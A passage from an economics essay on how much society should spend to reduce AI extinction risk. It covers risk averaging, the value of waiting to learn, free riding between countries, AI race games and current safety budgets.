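This makes disagreement about the risk less of an obstacle than it looks. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Suppose for simplicity that all of this is extinction risk in the coming decade. Someone who thinks each group equally likely to be right has a p of about 10 percent and should spend 15.8 percent of output. Averaging the two groups' ideal budgets gives only 11.6 percent. Even a 12 percent chance that the concerned group is right lifts p above the threshold.

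How much spending is justified can depend on how the estimates are averaged. Forecasters sometimes use a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of very high estimates. Here it gives a risk of about 1.5 percent, which would justify spending nothing. The ordinary average is correct for calculating expected deaths, provided the weights reflect how likely each group is to be right. The choice also matters within the researcher survey, whose median of 5 percent would justify spending 8.3 percent of output, while its mean of 16.2 percent would justify about 21 percent. The mean gives full weight to every answer of 80 or 90 percent, including any careless ones.

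The average of p is no longer enough to determine spending when the reducible share of the risk is related to p. Suppose that p is equally likely to be zero or 20 percent. If AI is dangerous because nobody can work out how to control it, the reducible share may be zero in exactly the cases where p is 20 percent, and people should spend nothing. If AI is dangerous because companies are careless, the reducible share might be 100 percent in those cases, and people should spend 23 percent of output. Both scenarios have an average p of 10 percent and are compatible with an average reducible share of one-half. Jones draws p and the reducible share independently, which rules out any such connection.

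Averaging estimates of the yearly risk can also mislead if the danger recurs. Humanity has a 37 percent chance of surviving a century if the yearly risk is a constant 1 percent, and a 99 percent chance if it is 0.01 percent. Someone who thinks the two risks equally likely should put the chance of survival at 68 percent, but the average yearly risk gives only 60 percent.

### Are the probabilities too poorly grounded to use?

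All these results come from multiplying a VSL by a risk that someone has judged rather than measured. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there is no frequency to check the estimates against. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A sceptic can reasonably ask whether multiplying such a belief by $10 million produces only false precision.

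Forecasters' track records don't help much in deciding whose risk estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers were known. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. They had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts had given 8.6 percent. This gives little reason to prefer the experts' higher estimate of extinction risk, because accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks across participants.

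One reply is that leaving the risk out has the same effect as assuming it is zero, as with EPA's air rules. But this doesn't show which number to use instead.

Deciding how much to spend often requires much less than an exact probability. For the baseline budget, people need to know only whether p is above 2.4 percent. Someone unsure whether p is 5 or 15 percent can still be confident that some spending is worthwhile. But serious estimates lie on both sides of the threshold, and the threshold depends on how effective safety work is, which has not been measured.

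The dispute over the risk matters less for cheap measures. On the superforecasters' estimate, a $10 billion American programme would be worth its cost if it removed about 3 percent of the extinction risk. On the experts' estimate, which is 37 times as high, it would have to remove only 0.08 percent. People who disagree this much about p could still agree on a programme that seemed likely to remove 5 percent of the risk, but not on giving up 15 percent of output. The objection is therefore strong against naming an exact share of output to spend, but much weaker against modest spending on projects with a good chance of working.

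### Waiting to learn

The average of p is again not enough if people can learn more about p before they commit. Jones cites *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), in which Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman show that delaying the adoption of a technology with large benefits and large costs can be best if the costs are irreversible. Extinction would be an irreversible cost, while a society that waits can still adopt AI later.

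The single gamble from Jones's earlier paper shows what this is worth. With γ = 2, AI brings growth of 10 percent a year. Total well-being is 325 without AI and 341.7 with safe AI, so people should accept any risk below 4.9 percent. Suppose that the risk, p, is equally likely to be zero or 8 percent. The average is 4 percent, so if people had to decide at once, they should use AI, which would give an expected total well-being of 328.

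Now suppose that a year of testing would reveal which risk is real. If AI proves safe, people start using it a year late and get a total of 341 units. If it proves dangerous, they do without it and get 325. The average is 333, five units more than using AI at once. Waiting is worth as much as cutting the risk by about 1.5 percentage points, even though testing doesn't make AI any safer.

Waiting for the tests is worthwhile only if they are accurate enough to change the decision. If they were right 75 percent of the time, waiting would still be worthwhile, with an expected total of 329.7. If they were right 60 percent of the time, the total would be 327.6, and people would do better not to wait. After a good result they would use AI as planned, and after a bad one their risk estimate would be 4.8 percent, so close to the cutoff that the choice would hardly matter.

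A government can slow a technology's development without stopping it while it learns about the dangers. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), as summarised by Gan, show that an adaptive speed limit, which changes as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case guarantee when nobody knows how that evidence will come in. Such a limit suits AI better than a fixed date because nobody knows whether the next year of testing will settle anything.

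Opinions have changed slowly so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its panel twice, nine months apart, how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology like electricity and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants moved by no more than one point. These forecasts are about AI's importance, not its danger, but they suggest that a year of watching from outside will not bring people whose p is 0.03 percent into agreement with people whose p is 10 percent. Direct tests of a finished system might teach them more.

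The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is more severe for safety spending than for the launch of AI, because postponing a launch keeps open the choice of whether to launch, while postponing safety research as AI development continues uses up time in which the research could have helped. If the danger comes in ten years and people spend the first five finding out whether p is 1 or 10 percent, they have only five years left to act on the answer. Research that both measures and reduces the risk avoids part of this problem, and it can be worth paying for even when the current estimate of p is below the threshold.

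## Who would pay, and what is spent now

The calculations so far treat society as one person who pays for safety and gets all of the benefit. But anyone who lowers the risk of extinction lowers it for everybody, including those who paid nothing. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and people who act separately usually buy too little of it. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and would lose all of that value if humanity went extinct. Shareholders who thought only of their investment would pay up to $10 billion to remove a 1 percent risk. At a VSL of $10 million, removing the same risk is worth $34 trillion to Americans. Those shareholders would therefore reject a safety measure that removed the risk for $50 billion, even though it would be worth far more than that to the country.

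Governments are also tempted to let others pay. In his May 2026 lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury), the Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh gives this as one of five reasons why societies spend too little on survival. He also says that future generations cannot vote or pay for their own protection, and that companies profit more from making AI powerful than from making it safe. He adds that estimates of the risk rest on very little data and may be too low, and that politicians get little credit for preventing a disaster.

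Free riding is less of a problem for some public goods, such as asteroid defence, an example given in an article from the Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank. One successful interception protects everyone, so a rich country may pay for it alone. A method for making AI safe could be similar if every developer were willing to use it, but a promise to go slowly is worth much less if one developer breaks it. Free riding cannot fully explain low spending, because Chevalier's figures imply that even on asteroid defence, the United States has paid only about $0.75 million per American life saved.

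### A country that counts only its own people

A country with 4 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people is roughly the size of the United States. Suppose that a programme would lower the extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points. If every life is worth $10 million, the programme is worth

0.1% × 8.2 billion × $10 million = $82 trillion

to the world and $3.3 trillion to the country. Counting only its own people therefore cuts what the country can justify spending by 96 percent. What remains is still $10,000 per citizen, because each citizen's own risk falls by as much as before.

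Some programmes are worth their cost to the world as a whole but not to any single country. Using cautious values, Shulman and Thornley estimate that reducing the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion to the United States. They point out that if this reduction cost $1 trillion, the United States should not fund it alone, but a group of countries should if they share the cost.

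The effect on the best level of spending is less obvious, because Jones's recommended shares already count only American lives and American money. The table applies Jones's baseline curve, with consistent units, to a hypothetical world of 25 countries, each with 4 percent of the world's people and all as rich as the United States. They face an extinction risk of 10 percent over the decade. The table covers two cases. Halving the reducible risk would take one country's yearly output in the first case and the yearly output of all 25 in the second.

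| Who pays | Share of output a year, if one country's output is enough | Share of output a year, if it takes all 25 |
|---|---|---|
| One country, while the others pay nothing | 15.8% | 0 |
| Every country, each counting only its own people | 0.8% each | 0 |
| Every country, under an agreement that counts everyone | 2.7% each | 15.8% each |

If one country's output is enough to reduce the risk, countries acting separately would each spend 0.8 percent of output instead of 2.7 percent, leaving a risk of 6.2 percent instead of 5 percent. For the United States, that is still about $255 billion a year, so national self-interest would justify a very large budget. If reducing the risk takes the output of all 25 countries, the first dollar buys $4.23 worth of survival worldwide but only 17 cents' worth at home, so no country would pay anything on its own unless the risk were above 59 percent.

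Agreement matters even more when the risk is low. On this curve, a country acting alone should spend nothing at a 1 percent risk, whatever the others do. If one country's output is enough, all 25 countries would spend 1.3 percent of output a year under an agreement. Jones's claim that a 1 percent risk justifies spending at least 1 percent of output is therefore easier to defend for a large group of rich countries than for the United States alone.

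Countries differ in size, and small ones have the most to gain from letting others pay. *Collective Action in an Asymmetric World* examined countries' pledges before the 2015 Paris climate conference and found that larger countries pledged much more relative to their national incomes. If AI safety follows the same pattern, a few large countries will pay for most of it.

### Payers with different incomes

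The example made every country as rich as the United States. In Jones's models, the value of a year of life, v, rises with consumption, so poorer people would pay a smaller share of their income for safety and accept more danger in return for growth. With γ = 2, the functions used earlier give these results:

| Consumption a year | Value of a year of life, v | Most a person would pay each year, for life, to remove a 1% risk | Highest one-time risk worth taking for 10% growth |
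|---|---|---|---|
| $14,000 | 0.75 | $100 | 21% |
| $28,000 | 2.5 | $680 | 10% |
| $56,000 | 6 | $3,200 | 4.9% |
| $112,000 | 13 | $12,900 | 2.4% |

The top row is a questionable case for the model. Jones notes that v should probably not fall below 1, since people would give up at least a year's consumption to live that year. With γ = 1 the differences are much smaller, and the acceptable risk falls only from 42 percent in the top row to 34 percent in the bottom row.

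A single cutoff for the world hides this disagreement. Suppose half of humanity consumes $28,000 a year and the other half $112,000. Adding up everyone's well-being gives a cutoff of 6.1 percent, while using average consumption, $70,000, gives 3.9 percent. But at any risk between 2.4 and 10 percent, the poorer half would want to use AI and the richer half would not. Since an extinction risk affects everyone, one group would have to live with the other's choice.

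Adding up the dollars people would pay favours the rich further. Each person in the richer half would pay about 19 times as much as each person in the poorer half, so the total mostly reflects what the rich want.

People have long disagreed about whether it is fair to use a lower VSL for poorer countries. Supporters argue that people in poor countries have other urgent needs. If a government applied the American figure where people consume $14,000 a year, it would spend money on small reductions in risk that its citizens would rather spend on food or schooling. Opponents argue that a poor person's death is just as bad as a rich person's. They say a low willingness to pay mostly shows that someone has little money, and that a company could use it to justify moving its most dangerous factories to the poorest places.

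That last worry does not apply to extinction, which would kill rich and poor alike wherever the laboratories were. Using a lower VSL for poor countries would instead reduce the total spending that seems justified worldwide, which could weaken those countries' claim to protection. It would also make the gamble on growth look better, as many poor people might want, and so could support their claim to growth.

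Economists sometimes correct for income by giving more weight to a poor person's dollar. With γ = 2, a dollar is worth 16 times as much to someone who consumes $14,000 as to someone who consumes $56,000. This weighting still does not make their lives count equally, because Jones's function gives the poorer person a well-being of 3 a year and the richer one 6.

A better approach is for countries to judge a shared programme using one value for every life, as American agencies do within the United States, and then divide the cost according to income. Governments have counted harm to people abroad before. Shulman and Thornley point out that the Biden administration did so in its estimate of the damage from carbon emissions.

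### When rivals hold back

Paying for safety is harder if it means falling behind a rival. Jones told Gilson that AI laboratories face "a classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each would rather race whatever the others do, though all would be better off if they all slowed down. In 2026, economists and philosophers found that this claim holds only under certain conditions.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. The result depends mainly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be.

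A simplified version shows why. Let winning be worth 1 and losing be worth 0, and let a catastrophe cost each side C. If both sides pause, each has an even chance of winning later, which is worth 0.5. A side that races while its rival pauses is sure to win unless there is a catastrophe, so it gets

0.85 − 0.15C.

That is less than 0.5 if C is above 2.3. If the rival is already racing and each racer adds its own 15 percent risk, pausing is still the better choice once C is above 2.8. There are then three possibilities:

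- If C is below 2.3, each side races whatever the other does, and only an agreement that someone can enforce will stop them.
- If C is between 2.3 and 2.8, each side will pause if it trusts the other to pause.
- If C is above 2.8, each side gains by pausing on its own.

Jones's utility function can give rough values for C. A person who dies loses 6 units of well-being for each year of life lost. If winning made a country's people ten times richer, they would gain 0.9 units a year with γ = 2, so C would be about 6.7 and the country should pause whatever its rival does. With γ = 1 they would gain 2.3 units, C would be about 2.6, and the choice would depend on trust. If winning made them 55 times richer, C would be 1.5 with γ = 1, and both sides would race. These figures leave out the fear of domination by the winner, which would give leaders more reason to race.

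Roussel and colleagues describe a case in which the leading state pauses because it expects to win anyway, while the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake. They also find that states are more willing to pause when winning brings a smaller advantage and when they are less sure that superintelligence is possible.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes the opposite, that a worse catastrophe does not deter anyone. Tan assumes that the race has already begun and that a side that waits faces the same danger as one that deploys. In the simplified game, the risk is therefore 15 percent whether one side races or both do. A side whose rival is racing loses 0.15C whether or not it races too, so C cancels out of the decision and racing is always better.

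The two papers therefore disagree mostly about whether one side's restraint makes the world safer when the other side continues. If the danger comes from a single system that someone will build anyway, Tan's assumption is closer to the truth. If each extra laboratory adds its own chance of an accident, restraint has some value even without an agreement.

Tan proposes making developers liable for catastrophes and requiring the winner to share its gains. If the winner in the simplified game had to give 30 percent of the prize to the loser, the two thresholds for C would fall from 2.3 and 2.8 to about 0.6 and 0.8. Liability is less convincing for extinction, since no court would remain to enforce it. Tan replies that the same failures would also cause smaller disasters, so the threat of paying for those would still make developers more careful.

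The danger must be greater for companies to hold back than for countries, because companies stand to lose only profits. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. A firm that gets ahead of safety research risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and even without an agreement the leader waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

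Suppose that both firms' profits would grow by 8 percent a year if they raced, and by 4 percent if they went only as fast as is safe. The firms do better by racing unless it brings a risk of disaster equivalent to at least 4 percent a year. If stopping the race also lowered the growth of people's own consumption by four points, then with v at 6 they would want it stopped at a risk of about 0.7 percent a year, because a disaster would take their lives as well as their incomes. At any risk between about 0.7 and 4 percent a year, the firms would gain from a race that the public should want to stop.

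Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a lead before its rival responds. Rules that require companies to disclose what their unreleased systems can do could therefore encourage them to slow down, even without limiting the pace of development.

Companies have said that they want their rivals to slow down with them. After reading the documents for Anthropic's share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would slow its development only if the rest of the industry did too. But a month later Anthropic announced a six-week training delay that did not depend on what its rivals did, which shows some willingness to act first.

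### What companies, governments and foundations spend

Nobody publishes a reliable total for AI safety spending, and the available figures count different things. Foundation spending is the easiest to measure. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 11 funders that gave about $550 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. The largest, Coefficient Giving, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. These totals count some grants twice and include some money for related work. The OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

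PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, uses a narrower definition of AI safety giving and gets a much lower total of $220 million for 2025.

There are only rough guesses of what companies spend on safety. *Safety Spending at Scale*, an online collection of estimates from EA Crux Project, puts the leading laboratories' safety spending at $400 million to $700 million in 2025. This includes work that also makes products better, such as training models on human feedback. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimates that the companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. If that means about 300 people, at $1 million each including computing power, they would cost $300 million, so the collection's estimate is at least of the right order of magnitude.

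EA Crux Project puts government spending at $100 million to $200 million in 2025, including some military work. Official announcements are often larger because they cover more. In October 2026 the British government announced £621 million for AI, including £415 million for four security programmes, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The money includes £70 million for a centre that deals with software vulnerabilities, and also pays for a new biosecurity laboratory, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in technology credits. Radar Digital's *UK announces £600 million for AI and biosecurity* (2026) gives the public share of the laboratory's funding as £100 million. The centre and the laboratory may reduce the harm from misuse of AI, but neither is research on keeping AI under human control.

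| Payer | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations, 2025 | $220 million to $550 million | Strict AI safety at the low end, related work at the high end |
| Foundations, expected in 2026 | $1.8 billion | Includes related work |
| AI companies, 2025 | $400 million to $700 million | A guess, including some product work |
| Governments, 2025 | $100 million to $200 million | A guess, including standards, testing and military work |

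Universities add $50 million to $100 million, which brings the total for 2025 to between $0.8 billion and $1.6 billion. One percent of US output, more than $310 billion, is about 200 to 400 times as much. If the foundations gave what they expected to give in 2026 and everyone else increased their spending by half, the total would be around $3 billion, or 0.01 percent of US output. US spending alone is even smaller relative to US output, because some of these payers are in other countries.

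Spending $3 billion would be worthwhile for Americans alone if it lowered the extinction risk by about one in a million. Present budgets are therefore easy to justify even for a country that considers only its own people. They are also tiny compared with private AI investment in the United States, which was $285.9 billion in 2025 according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. Raising $100 billion a year, a sum he considers easy to justify, would take the equivalent of 35 percent of that investment.

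The field may struggle to use much more money soon. In PierreChuzeville's scenario, foundations and donors have $6.8 billion a year to give to strict AI safety from 2028, but researchers can use only $0.9 billion of it well that year and cannot use the full amount well until 2033. All of the new money comes from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, also expects the next wave of giving to depend on OpenAI and Anthropic listing their shares. If so, funding for safety research will rise and fall with the fortunes of AI companies, regardless of the level of danger.

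### What the public and officials say

Opinion polls show wide support for caution but do not measure how much people would pay for it. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In a 2023 poll, about 60 percent supported a six-month pause, and in another that year, 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction.

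None of these questions asked people what they would give up. If AI would raise growth to 10 percent a year, a one-year delay would cost each American about $6,900 a year, and many supporters of a pause might change their minds if they had to pay that much. A useful survey would ask people whether they would pay a given tax to lower the risk by a given amount, and would vary both the tax and the amount. It would also have to check that people offer more to reduce the risk by one percentage point than by one in a million.

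Officials have started to use the economists' reasoning. In his lecture, Leigh explains the VSL and reports Jones's finding that spending 1 percent of output a year can be worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. He also says Jones's baseline result is 8 percent, but that figure is the average of the simulations. Both figures are too high because they come from the equation that mixes years with decades.

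Leigh wants governments to ask how each powerful new technology changes the yearly risk of extinction, as well as what it does for jobs and growth, but he does not propose a budget. Australia has about a third of 1 percent of the world's people, so it would get very little of the benefit from any safety work it paid for. Leigh suggests it specialise in one area, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity or AI testing, and work with the other countries that have set up AI safety institutes.
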